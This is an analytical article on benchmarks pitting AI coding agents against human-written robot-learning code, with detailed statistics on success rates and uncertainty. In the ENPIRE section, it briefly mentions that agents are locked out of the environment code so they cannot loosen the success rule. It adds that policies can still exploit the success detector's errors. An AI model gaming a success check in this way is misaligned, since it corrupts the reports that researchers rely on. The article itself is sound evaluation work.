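| Robomimic square nut, reinforcement learning | 1 | 12% | +36 | +23 | 4% |

The six ManiSkill entries in the first row make up less than a fifth of the benchmark but account for almost half of the largest lead. They also account for 58% of Gemini's 20-point lead and all of the average model's 12.8-point lead. On the remaining 26 entries, the seven models on average did no better than the reference.

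Two weak models and the seven Meta-World tasks with perfect references pull down the average in that last result. Without the six entries, Gemini still leads by about 10 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6, DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2 by about 5 each, and Kimi-K2-Thinking by 2. GLM-4.6 trails by 6 and Qwen3 Coder-Plus by 24. So five of the seven models remain ahead, but their leads are small enough that the uncertainty in each score starts to matter.

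Pull-cube and peg-standing each count twice in the average because the benchmark includes them in both settings. The work differs between settings, since the from-scratch agent has to write the missing code. But each task has the same reference score in both, so if the 12% for peg-standing is too low, the error affects the average twice.

### What the first drafts show

On pushing, pulling and peg-standing, the models wrote 35 first drafts, seven for each of the five entries. Nine crashed, and the other 26 all led to policies with a 100% success rate.

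That record makes it seem unlikely that human reward designers had tried and failed to solve these tasks. In the peg task, a model may simply have written a more sensible reward than ManiSkill's, which gives too much credit for holding the peg too high. The reference run may also have been too short. An engineer who was allowed to revise the code could have fixed either problem, though nobody measured how long that would have taken.

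For these five entries, running code and reading the results mainly helped agents fix crashes. Agents had more to improve on peg insertion. Every model's first draft beat the reference, with scores from 6% to 94%, and later revisions helped four of the seven models, including GLM-4.6, which went from 6% to 81%.

The seven Meta-World tasks with imperfect references are better evidence of engineering through trial and error. In one, where the arm must insert an object into a hole, no first draft reached the 50% reference, but five of the seven agents finished above it, scoring 70% to 100%. Because results varied widely between models, the gain across these seven tasks is 44 points for the best model on each task but 12 for the average model.

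On the other seven Meta-World tasks, the published code already succeeds every time, so an agent can at best tie it. Including these tasks lowers the average lead, so the headline figure depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agents.

### The task on which every agent did worse

Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, is the only task where no model reached the reference of 73%. Three models scored 62%, GPT-5.2 scored 44%, and the other three scored 12% or less.

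This was an improving task, so the agents began with the working code. An agent that changed nothing should have scored about 73%, provided it trained for as long as the reference. The likely explanations are that the agents damaged a good program and failed to go back to it, or that they had less training time than the reference. The first would be a failure of engineering judgement. The second would make the comparison unfair to the agents here and raise the question of whether unequal training time helped them elsewhere.

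Agents also made things worse on tasks other than push-T. The 21 improving tasks and seven models give 147 combinations, and in 29 of them the final policy scored below the code the agent had started with. Seven of those were on push-T and four were on a Meta-World pushing task, where Kimi-K2-Thinking lowered the success rate from 54% to 2%.

### What beating the default code is worth

Lei and colleagues defend the reference on the grounds that widely used expert code is a real standard of practice, which is a good argument for including it. Many research projects start by downloading this code, and some use it unchanged as the baseline for a new method, so an agent that can produce a better policy from it saves researchers work.

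The argument is strongest in the improving setting, where the agent starts from the published code and that code's score is the natural baseline. In 114 of the 147 combinations, the agent finished with a higher success rate than the code it was given. Without the four ManiSkill tasks that have the most doubtful references, the agent improved on the code in 86 of 119 combinations, or 72%. Some of the small gains will be luck, since the search tries several versions and keeps the best. But the improvements cover all four platforms and both ways of learning, and many are far too large for luck to explain.

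But widespread use doesn't make the code a measure of human ability. Researchers who use a platform's default settings often have no reason to improve them, because they are studying something else. A specialist whose job was to get the peg standing would keep working after the first run. The results support using these agents to improve published robot-learning code, preferably with a check that the original wasn't better. How the agents compare with that specialist is unknown, because RoboCoach-Bench never gave a person the same assignment.

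## How success rates are counted and how uncertain they are

Three of the agents that fell short of the 73% reference on push-t scored 62%. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how many episodes produced each figure and what counted as a success. If each agent's score comes from 16 episodes, as the printed numbers suggest, luck could easily explain the 11-point difference.

### From an episode to a count

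Small choices in the rule for counting an episode as a success can change the success rate a great deal. In Atasever and colleagues' ManiSkill tests, counting success at any point instead of at the end raised the average by 22 points. Loosening the height tolerance from 5 mm to 1 cm would pass many of the pegs that ManiSkill now fails. Letting a robot retry within an episode, as in the ENPIRE study, also raises the rate.

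Every success rule also needs a time limit. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) gave a low-cost arm 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and counted a ball still in the gripper at that point as a failure. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) found that its policies turned a mug upright more often on the physical robot than in simulation, the reverse of what the team expected. The simulator stopped each episode at a fixed time, while the human operators let the robot continue. When the team cut off the physical episodes at the simulator's limit, the physical success rate fell to a similarly low level. In *LADDER*, a benchmark of long tasks discussed below, the time a system spends computing does not count toward the limit.

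The starting states matter just as much. The Toyota team note that they could raise or lower a success rate by changing how widely the starting positions varied. They aimed for tasks with a success rate near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Cowling used ten fixed arrangements of the balls and ran the main tests at roughly half the brightness of the demonstrations. Different arrangements or a brighter room might have given different rates for the same policies.

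A yes-or-no rule also gives zero to both a robot that nearly finishes and one that never moves. Partial credit separates them. The Toyota team divided long tasks into milestones, such as grasping the apple, and scored the share completed. On two of their hardest tasks, slicing an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor, one type of policy always completed some milestones, while the other sometimes completed none. But partial credit depends on how the designer divides the task, and a high score doesn't mean the robot ever finishes.

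People who judge physical episodes also make mistakes. A second group of reviewers checked about a quarter of the Toyota team's rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those they checked, or about one rollout in a set of 50.

### The uncertainty in a count

Suppose a policy has a fixed chance p of success and each of n episodes is independent. The observed success rate then varies from one set of episodes to the next, with a standard error of

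√(p(1 − p)/n)

The true success rate p is unknown, so the standard error formula uses the observed rate instead. The observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

The approximation is inaccurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. For k successes, its lower limit is the value of p at which the chance of k or more successes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%.

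| Successes | Rate | Standard error | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 16 | 62.5% | 12.1 points | 35% to 85% |
| 15 of 16 | 93.8% | 6.1 points | 70% to 99.8% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 0 | 79% to 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% |

For 15 successes in 16 trials, the approximate interval would extend to 106%, which is impossible. For 16 successes in 16 trials, the standard error is zero, although a policy that fails one time in ten would succeed in all 16 trials about 19% of the time.

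When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on physical robots, using the same ten arrangements, the two success counts differed by 2 on average. Chance alone would give an average difference of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time.

### Episode counts in RoboCoach-Bench

All 21 of the agents' final ManiSkill scores strictly between 0% and 100% match a success rate over 16 episodes, rounded to a whole percentage, although only 15 of the 99 whole percentages in that range do. If each score came from 100 episodes, as Lei and colleagues state, this would be extremely unlikely. Scores on the other platforms suggest different episode counts.

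| Scores | Episodes that fit | Standard error at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, agents | 16 | 12.5 points |
| Meta-World, tasks trained one at a time | 20 | 11.2 points |
| Meta-World, ten tasks trained together | 50 | 7.1 points |
| Robomimic | 50 | 7.1 points |
| RoboTwin | 100 | 5.0 points |

On Meta-World and Robomimic, the reference scores fit the same episode counts as the agents' scores. The ManiSkill reference scores may well come from 100 episodes. RoboTwin is the only platform where the agents' scores imply 100 episodes, though the final scores on its cabinet and phone tasks are all even numbers, which fits 50 episodes. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, and only the evaluation logs could confirm them.

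For push-t, the comparison is then 10 successes in 16 against 73 in 100. Fisher's exact test keeps the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often a random division of them between the two policies would be at least as unlikely as the real one. This probability, the p-value, is 0.39, so the data are not good evidence that these three agents made the policy worse. Even with 100 episodes per policy, 62 successes against 73 would give a p-value of 0.13. A study would need about 300 episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

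Three of the other agents succeeded in at most 2 of 16 push-t episodes, which is far too few to be bad luck. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 7 of 16, which gives a p-value of 0.04, but that is weak evidence because any of the seven models could have scored low by chance.

Large gains like the one on the peg task easily pass this kind of check. But the rise from 2% to 8% on tool-hanging probably represents an increase from 1 success in 50 trials to 4 in 50, which would not be statistically significant (p = 0.36).

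The results on physical robots are closer to the borderline of statistical significance. Lei and colleagues compared the agent's policies with human-engineered ones on four tasks, using 10 rollouts per policy on two of them and 18 on the other two. Converted back into counts, the published rates give 32 successes in 56 rollouts (57%) for the human-engineered policies and 42 in 56 (75%) for the agent's. Fisher's test on these totals gives a p-value of 0.07, but pooling ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. An exact test that compares the policies within each task and then combines the results gives 0.04. The agent's policies had the higher success rate on all four tasks, so they probably were better, but most of the evidence would disappear if a few rollouts had gone the other way.

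### Training again gives a different policy

All these tests treat the policy as fixed, but training also involves chance, for instance in the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. Running the same code with a different random seed produces a different policy, which may be better or worse. A thousand episodes of one policy can therefore give a precise estimate of its success rate but little information about the code that produced it.

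Suppose a team trains R policies with the same code and tests each on n episodes. The variance of their average success rate is

σ²/R + E[p(1 − p)]/(Rn)

where p is the true success rate of a policy, σ² is how much p varies between training runs, and E denotes the average over those runs. More episodes shrink only the second term, while more training runs shrink both.

For example, suppose the policies a method trains have an average success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between training runs. Testing one policy on 100 episodes estimates the method's average success rate with a standard error of 11.1 points, and testing it on 1,000 episodes lowers the error only to 10.1. Testing five policies on 20 episodes each lowers it to 6.6 points with the same 100 episodes in total, but requires five times as much training.

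The size of σ varies from case to case. In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a simulator for reinforcement learning, five runs with different seeds had final rewards that varied by about 7%. The seed alone caused this variation, since five runs with the same seed produced identical policies. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), average success over twelve household tasks had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 1.7 points across retraining runs, though averaging smooths out much larger changes on single tasks.

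*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) shows how large the effect can be on a physical task. Four copies of a small VLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Their errors in predicting the actions in unseen demonstrations differed by only about 1%, so the usual check during training did not reveal the problem. Another type of policy in the same study varied no more between seeds than chance would explain.

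Most studies collect too little data to separate differences between training runs from chance variation between trials. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), three training runs on a cylinder pick-and-place task produced policies with success rates of 82.5%, 85% and 92.5%, each measured over 40 trials. Chance alone would produce about this much variation if all three policies were equally good.

An agent adds randomness even before training begins, because it may write different code each time it starts over. To measure the agent, R therefore has to be the number of complete development runs. Lei and colleagues report one final score for each model and task, with no spread over repeated runs, so a model's score on a single task could come from an unusually good or bad attempt.

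### Picking the best result

Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upward, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. If seven policies are equally good and their errors are roughly normal, the expected best score is 1.35 standard errors above the true rate. At a true rate of 50%, that is about 7 percentage points with 100 episodes per policy and 17 points with 16 episodes. The bias is smaller when the policies differ in quality, and it also shrinks near 100%, where scores vary less.

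The bias affects RoboCoach-Bench's best-model-per-task average. On the task of hitting a block with a hammer, the seven agents scored between 42% and 54%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. With 100 episodes, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, so these scores are no evidence that any model was better than the others. The benchmark's summary uses the 54% score to report a gain of 14 points over the 40% reference. The agents' average of 49% suggests a gain of 9 points.

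The seven agents that scored above the reference were all compared with the same measurement of 40%, so their results are not seven separate pieces of evidence. If that measurement was low by chance, every agent looks better than it should. Pooling the agents' episodes and comparing them with the reference gives a p-value of about 0.1.

The agent's own search may add to the bias. In the improving setting, among cases where both the first draft and the final version ran, Lei and colleagues report that 60.5% of final scores were higher than the first draft's, 39.5% were unchanged and none were lower. If the final versions had been evaluated afresh, a few unchanged policies should have scored lower by luck. Across the whole benchmark, more than two dozen final scores between 0% and 100% also exactly match the first draft's. A policy that succeeds half the time would get the same number of successes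 in two separate sets of 16 episodes only 14% of the time, and in two sets of 50 only 8% of the time.

The likely explanation is that the system kept the first draft as its best version and reused the recorded score. Each final score would then be the highest of several noisy measurements, while the reference was measured once. Taking the highest score from ten equally good versions would raise the result by about 1.5 standard errors on average, enough to account for many of the smaller gains.

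The same problem arises within a single training run. Engineers save checkpoints, copies of the network at different stages, and may report the best one. Comparing checkpoints is reasonable, since *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found that success generally rises with training, but at a pace that depends on the policy and the task. In one run in *Reverse to Advance*, successive rounds of training scored 75%, 95%, 85%, 92.5%, 100% and 97.5% on picking up and placing a cube. The best and last scores differ by one trial in 40. Reporting the last checkpoint, or another one fixed in advance, avoids choosing a checkpoint by its score.

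Developers who want the best version can choose it on one set of episodes and then score it once on fresh seeds, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate the final score. Re-running the old seeds isn't enough, because the policy keeps any advantage it got from those starting states. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with the same seeds. The three results typically differed by 1.4 percentage points, and never by more than 4.1. Fresh seeds from the same scenes still don't show how a policy performs in unfamiliar conditions, which RLE-Bench's hidden evaluation is meant to test.

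### Current practice in comparing policies

The Toyota team's study is a useful model for careful testing. The team ran 50 physical or 200 simulated rollouts per task for each policy and condition, except for a few simulated tasks with missing data. On the physical robots, evaluators didn't know which policy they were running, and they used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. They ran every policy from one starting scene, in random order, before moving to the next scene, so changes in lighting or wear affected all policies about equally.

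Even 200 episodes were often too few to tell two policies apart on a single task. The team pretrained policies on many tasks, tuned each to a single task, and compared it with a policy trained on that task alone. Under normal conditions, the tuned policies were significantly better on only 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks, although they were clearly better across all the tasks together. The team warn that small samples mean "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise." Their own uncertainty intervals don't cover variation between training runs, which they say would be very expensive to measure.

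Researchers usually run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). Running a few more trials after an unclear result and testing again invalidates an ordinary test, because each extra test is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. Someone who tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points will find a false difference about 14% of the time.

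Sequential tests allow the evaluator to check the results repeatedly as trials come in. STEP, the 2025 method, requires the evaluator to choose an error rate and a maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, the test either ends with one policy judged better or continues. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence X that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

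Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ(1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new policy and the old one, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a bet between 0 and 1 that the method sets using only earlier trials. If ξ is fixed at 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 when the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, halved when the reverse happens, and unchanged when they tie. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who accepts a 5% error rate can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and no losses, that takes eight wins.

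On the Toyota team's data, comparing policies took fewer trials with partial credit. In a simulated task of putting away fruit, N-SCORE needed 10 trials per policy with partial credit, while STEP needed 40 with yes-or-no scores. On the physical apple-slicing task, 29 trials were enough with partial credit, but the yes-or-no comparison was still undecided after all 50. However, partial credit measures progress through the task, and a policy that gets further on average doesn't necessarily finish more often.

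Sequential tests suit physical robots, where each trial takes someone's time. In simulation, it's usually easier to run several hundred episodes, which would have settled the push-t question. Neither approach accounts for the uncertainty from retraining or selection when it compares only two finished policies. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) shows a simple way to report more than one source of uncertainty, giving the spread over three training seeds and, separately, intervals for the 500 rollouts that each trained policy ran on each group of tasks.

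### What an average over unlike tasks can hide

An average success rate is easiest to interpret when the tasks are similar. *LADDER* (2026) varies the number of objects that a robot must move from 1 to 10, while keeping the scenes and object sizes the same. Policies that received the whole instruction at once succeeded in 85.4% of one-step episodes, 26.9% of two-step episodes and none of the five-step ones. An average over all lengths would depend mainly on how many short tasks the designers included, and would not show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

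Outranking an older policy shows progress, but it doesn't show that a robot is reliable enough to use. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) put the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore π0, the leading policy of October 2024, on the same benchmark at about 100 to 1 in favor. Yet on one set of physical-robot tests, the top language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks.

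Averaging across tasks in RoboCoach-Bench cancels much of the luck in individual scores. If the episode counts inferred above are right, Gemini's 20-point average lead over the reference has a standard error of about 1.4 points from luck in the episodes. Gemini's results vary much more between tasks, from 35 points below the reference to 88 above it. Treating the 32 entries as a random sample of possible tasks gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 31 points for the lead.

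Without the six ManiSkill entries that contribute most, Gemini still leads the reference by 10 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 19. Four other models also stay ahead, but their intervals include zero. These intervals are rough because the designers chose the tasks deliberately and included some twice. They suggest that Gemini's lead would probably persist on similar tasks, while the other four models might do no better than the published code.

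## ENPIRE: agents on physical robots against a method with human help

RoboCoach-Bench takes most of its scores from simulators, whereas ENPIRE is a harness in which coding agents improve policies on physical robots. Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley published it in June 2026. They report that their agents mastered pin insertion faster than "a frontier human-in-the-loop method". That method comes from an earlier paper, which tested insertion on a different robot and trained its policy without anyone taking the controls.

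### Building an environment that resets and scores itself

In the first stage, people and agents work together to build what the agents need to experiment without supervision. They start with safety limits, which keep the arms inside a region just large enough for the task. If an arm leaves the region, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets. The gripper also has a force limit, so a badly aimed push stalls instead of breaking something.

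The robot then needs a success detector. A person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specifies how accurate and how fast the detector must be. The agent then writes code to meet those requirements. For a task with zip ties, the agent's detector checks two camera views, because the strap can look threaded from one angle when it isn't. The agent got this detector's response time below 150 milliseconds. The agent could study the detector's errors on the labelled test images, but it couldn't train the detector on those images or change how accuracy was calculated.

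For pin insertion, the robot must insert a pin into a 4 mm hole. The written request specifies a reward of 1 if the pin is fully inserted and held in place, and 0 otherwise. The agent's detector combines the alignment of pin and hole in the camera image, the depth the gripper has reached, and the force on the arm. The request also specifies a reset routine that picks up a pin and holds it over the hole before each episode, so the policy trains only on the last and most precise part of the task. The agent builds such routines from existing tools for finding objects, planning collision-free movements and grasping.

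People assess the environment code, and the agent revises it in response. Once the code is final, the agents can use it but not edit it, so they can't raise their scores by loosening the success rule. A policy can still benefit from the detector's mistakes, because the same detector supplies both the training reward and the score.

### Improving the policy without people

At the start of the second stage, each agent receives instructions, training code it may rewrite, and the goal of succeeding in 50 consecutive episodes. It has unrestricted internet access and can run commands without asking for approval. For pin insertion, the agents tried imitation learning, reinforcement learning, and combinations of the two.

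The full fleet has eight identical stations. Each has two six-jointed YAM arms, three or four cameras, a computer with one graphics processor, and its own agent. The agents share their code through Git, a version-control system, so an agent at one station can copy a change that worked at another.

The project page charts one pin-insertion run in which a team of agents tried 86 ideas in roughly three hours. A few of those ideas produced most of the progress. Xiao and colleagues attribute 10.8 percentage points to a term that keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour during reinforcement learning. Mixing demonstrations into the training data added 3.8 points, an adjustment for the robot's controller added 1.3, and a smaller batch size added 0.9.

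One version of the chart also has a step labelled "Re-evaluate" that adds 12.5 points, more than any change to the training. If the agents only tested their policies again at this step, part of the climb is luck, because the chart plots the average of the agents' best scores so far, and repeated testing can raise a best score but never lower it.

### Results on one robot and on eight

The study compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. Their first task was a version of Push-T, the block-pushing task on which every RoboCoach-Bench agent fell short of the reference. Here the agents wrote the control code themselves instead of training a network.

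All three agents solved Push-T in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success within about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the physical robot, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues explain that friction, contact and the robot's movements vary between real attempts, whereas the simulator behaves consistently. An agent's success in simulation is therefore weak evidence that it can develop the same skill on a physical robot.

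The team also measured how much faster a larger fleet finds a good policy. The last column of the table shows the number of robots multiplied by the hours, including idle time.

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Robot-hours, one robot and eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 and 16 |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | More than 1.5 and about 5.3 |

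Eight robots were roughly two and a half times as fast as one but used about three times as many robot-hours, partly because the robots spent more time idle. Xiao and colleagues define mean robot utilisation as the share of research time in which a robot is running an experiment. It fell as the fleet grew because agents in larger teams spent more time reading about each other's work. Robots also sit idle while an agent writes code, debugs or waits for its language model's output.

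Token use, the main running cost of a language model, grew faster than the fleet. Mean token utilisation (tokens consumed per minute) was roughly proportional to fleet size up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. The total tokens needed to find a successful policy increased much more than the time decreased. A large fleet makes sense for a laboratory that needs a policy quickly, but a laboratory short of robots or money would get more from a small one.

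The harness affected the results too. On an easier version of Push-T, Codex with GPT-5.5 was the fastest combination, and Opus 4.7 did worse inside Codex than inside Claude Code. What the agents learned on pin insertion also helped them with a new task, seating a graphics card in a motherboard. They reached a high success rate when they received a written summary of those lessons at the start.

### Success within eight tries

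ENPIRE's headline result is a 99% success rate on several tasks. In this study, an episode counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If every try had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the success rate for the episode would be

1 − (1 − p)⁸

This equals 99% when p is about 44%. A policy that fails more often than it succeeds could therefore reach 99%.

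The tries aren't independent, however, because the policy can see what went wrong and adjust. If it succeeds 20% of the time on the first try and 50% of the time on each later one, its success rate over eight tries is 99.4%. Another policy might succeed on the first try from 99% of starting positions and repeat the same mistake eight times from the rest, which also gives 99%. The 99% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often the robot succeeds on the first try.

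Xiao and colleagues chose the measure to reward recovery as well as precision. That is reasonable for a robot that can safely try again, but less suitable where a failed push damages the part or every extra try slows a production line. A score over eight tries also can't be compared directly with a score for single attempts.

Meeting the goal of 50 successes in a row also establishes only a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 94% on a policy's true success rate, since a policy that succeeds 94% of the time would manage such a streak about 5% of the time. (The two-sided exact interval used for the earlier studies would start at 93%.) Showing that a policy succeeds at least 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row.

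Even the bound of 94% holds only if the agent picked the 50 episodes in advance. If it kept testing until it saw 50 successes in a row, a policy with a 94% success rate would need about 350 episodes on average. If each episode allowed eight independent tries, a policy that succeeded on only about 30% of tries would succeed in 94% of episodes.

### The human-in-the-loop method

ENPIRE is supposed to outpace PLD ("Probe, Learn, Distill"), which Xiao, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025). Several of them later worked on ENPIRE. PLD starts with a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on demonstrations. It leaves the VLA unchanged while a small second network learns to correct the VLA's actions through reinforcement learning. The two together then generate new demonstrations for training the VLA further.

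| | PLD, peg insertion | ENPIRE, pin insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | One Franka arm | One to eight stations with two YAM arms each |
| Time to about 100% success | Within 2 hours | More than 1.5 hours with one robot, about 40 minutes with eight |
| What the time covers | Reinforcement learning with a finished method | The agents' research, including failed ideas |
| Human work not counted | 200 demonstrations by remote control, and examples for a success detector | Building the environment with the agents |

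The PLD paper reports training "without human interventions" after the demonstrations were complete, whereas "human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person steps in while the policy is learning. During peg insertion, people's one job was to move the hole around at random so that the policy would see more variety. The comparison is therefore with a method that needed human preparation and some help with resets, but no expert corrections to the robot's movements.

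Xiao and colleagues report no new run of PLD on pin insertion, and the charts on ENPIRE's project page compare only agents and fleet sizes. The PLD study did use YAM arms, but it used them to install a graphics card and trained each of the four stages for up to eight hours. The claim is most likely based on the two hours published for PLD on the Franka arm.

The one-robot times don't show that ENPIRE was faster, because "more than 1.5 hours" and "within 2 hours" could be the same length of time. With eight robots, ENPIRE clearly took less elapsed time, but it used more than five robot-hours, while PLD used at most two. The tasks also differ in their parts and starting positions, and the PLD study doesn't mention a limit of eight tries. After further training, PLD's VLA succeeded in all 30 test insertions.

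The two times also measure different kinds of work. PLD's two hours leave out the months or years that researchers spent developing the method, whereas ENPIRE's time includes the search for a good training method, which puts the agents at a disadvantage in the comparison. But ENPIRE's time leaves out the whole first stage, building the environment, and the paper gives no total for it. ENPIRE describes this human effort as a one-time effort that serves all the later experiments. That's fair for a laboratory that will use the same environment many times, but for someone who needs a single pin-insertion policy, building the environment could easily take longer than the time saved.

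The agents also started with an existing training method. Their code was built around PLD's own reinforcement-learning system and included a store for human demonstrations that the training could draw on. ENPIRE's result therefore partly reflects PLD's method, with improvements from the agents. The team had already installed PLD's code on the YAM stations, so they could have measured how much the agents added by running that code unchanged with the same resets and success detector. The physical-robot tests in which Lei and colleagues gave both sides the same VLA and the same training time came closer to this kind of control.

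### What people still did

ENPIRE's second stage depends on a lot of human engineering. People chose the tasks, built the stations and set up the low-level control of the arms. The agents combined perception and planning tools from earlier research. The team also connected the robots to a training system that collects data and updates the policy at the same time, which takes considerable work on a physical robot.

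For each new task, a person must write the description, record successes and failures, set the requirements for the detector and assess the resulting code. Xiao and colleagues say that reward design needs human effort only for the recordings and the requirements. This seems right for the detector, but it doesn't cover the rest of the environment or the laboratory. In the acknowledgements, they thank five people for "fleet operation". "Without human intervention" is therefore best read as describing how the agents developed the policies. Within those limits, the agents took over engineering decisions, including the choice of learning method, which Eureka and CaP-X had fixed in advance.

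### Later systems compared with expert programs

Two later projects from overlapping groups of researchers compare agents directly with expert-written programs, but only in simulation. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents write robot-control programs, trace failures through detailed logs, and save successful repairs in a library for later tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE picked up a soda can and a radio in 88% of episodes each, while the expert-written programs picked up the can in 72% and the radio in 36%.

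The human figures are identical to those in CaP-X, so Lu and colleagues appear to have reused them. Each rate comes from 25 episodes. The difference on the soda can task, 22 successes against 18, could easily be chance (p = 0.29), but the difference on the radio task, 22 against 9, almost certainly isn't (p = 0.0003). With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE succeeded in every episode of both tasks.

ASPIRE practised on ten other versions of each scene. During the test, it wrote its program in blocks and saw the result of each block before writing the next. Like CaP-Agent0, it could therefore recover from mistakes in a way that the fixed human script couldn't.

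Lu and colleagues also compared recordings of a person steering the robot with programs written by four models. To get an upright book under a low shelf, the person tilted it and slid it in. None of the models' programs did this. Opus 5.5's program knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of episodes. The person steered the robot rather than programming it, so this doesn't compare the models with an engineer.

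Berkeley's Graph-as-Policy (*GaP*; Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has the closer comparison with an engineer. Its agents connect ready-made skills, such as finding an object or planning a grasp, into a flow chart. The robot then follows the flow chart without the agents, although some of the steps still call vision models. An expert also built a flow chart by hand for one simulated task, in which two arms lift a crate off a stack, turn it over and put it on a washing machine's table.

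The expert's version succeeded in 148 of 150 trials and the agents' in 143, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.17). The average times were almost the same, at 176 and 179 seconds. In a continuous three-hour run, the expert's version completed 58 crates and the agents' 55. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents approach the reliability of hand-tuned engineering, which is a fair description. Still, seven failures instead of two would matter in a factory, because somebody has to deal with each one.

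This comparison covers more of the engineer's job than Eureka's did, because both sides wrote a complete robot program and ran it under the same conditions. The agents worked with a library of 51 skills and knew the exact shapes of the objects and the range of their starting positions. Their main potential advantage is cost, since generating a flow chart takes fewer than 30 model calls and costs about one cent. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the expert worked, so the study doesn't show how much labour the agents would save.

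Berkeley announced further results in November 2026. According to 张 (2026), in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Ambi Robotics used the approach to update its parcel-sorting robots. In tests, the updates produced a gain of more than 15,000 parcels per robot per year, or about 41 a day, over the company's previous software. The company has installed them on about 30% of its US fleet. The article doesn't give the robots' usual volume or compare the agents with engineers working on the same update.

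## Anthropic's quadruped tests: expert hours and human teams

Most of the comparisons so far leave out how long a person would need to do the agent's work. Two Anthropic tests include working time, both with four-legged robots (quadrupeds). In the first, a model trains a simulated quadruped, and Anthropic equates a passing score with four hours of expert effort. In the second, Project Fetch, Anthropic timed teams of its staff as they programmed a robot dog with or without Claude.

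Recent Claude models usually pass the first test, and one, working alone, finished four of the Project Fetch tasks about 19 times faster than the quicker human team. But Anthropic says very little about the experts behind the four-hour figure, and the team members were new to robotics.

### A score worth four hours

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. The cards from 2025 and early 2026 include a suite of AI-research tasks, in one of which the model must train a quadruped robot to perform well at a movement task within a limited training budget. The card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes this as a test of the model's ability to develop reinforcement-learning algorithms and tune them for a robot's body.

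The published scores cover two variants, "no hyperparameter" and "no reward function", which the cards don't define. Presumably the model starts with training code that lacks either the training settings, such as the learning rate, or the reward function. The second variant would then be much the same task as Eureka's.

The passing threshold is 12 points and comes from experts' baselines. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) equates it to four hours of human effort. Anthropic doesn't explain in the cards what the points measure, so the table gives each best score as a multiple of the threshold. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

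| Model | Card | Best run, no hyperparameters | Best run, no reward function | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.25 | Not given | Well below the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.62 | 1.60 | Median above the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.75 | 1.83 | Median above the threshold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.56 | 1.49 | Median above the threshold |
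| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2.57 | Not given | Not given |

If the threshold stayed the same, the best score rose by less than a third between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The typical result improved much more. Opus 4 crossed the threshold in only one run, while Opus 4.5's median run crossed it in both variants.

The median is a better guide than the best score, because the best score depends on the number of attempts. By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was running each evaluation 30 times and reporting the maximum score for most evaluations. A model with a 5% chance of passing each run would pass at least once in 30 runs about 79% of the time.

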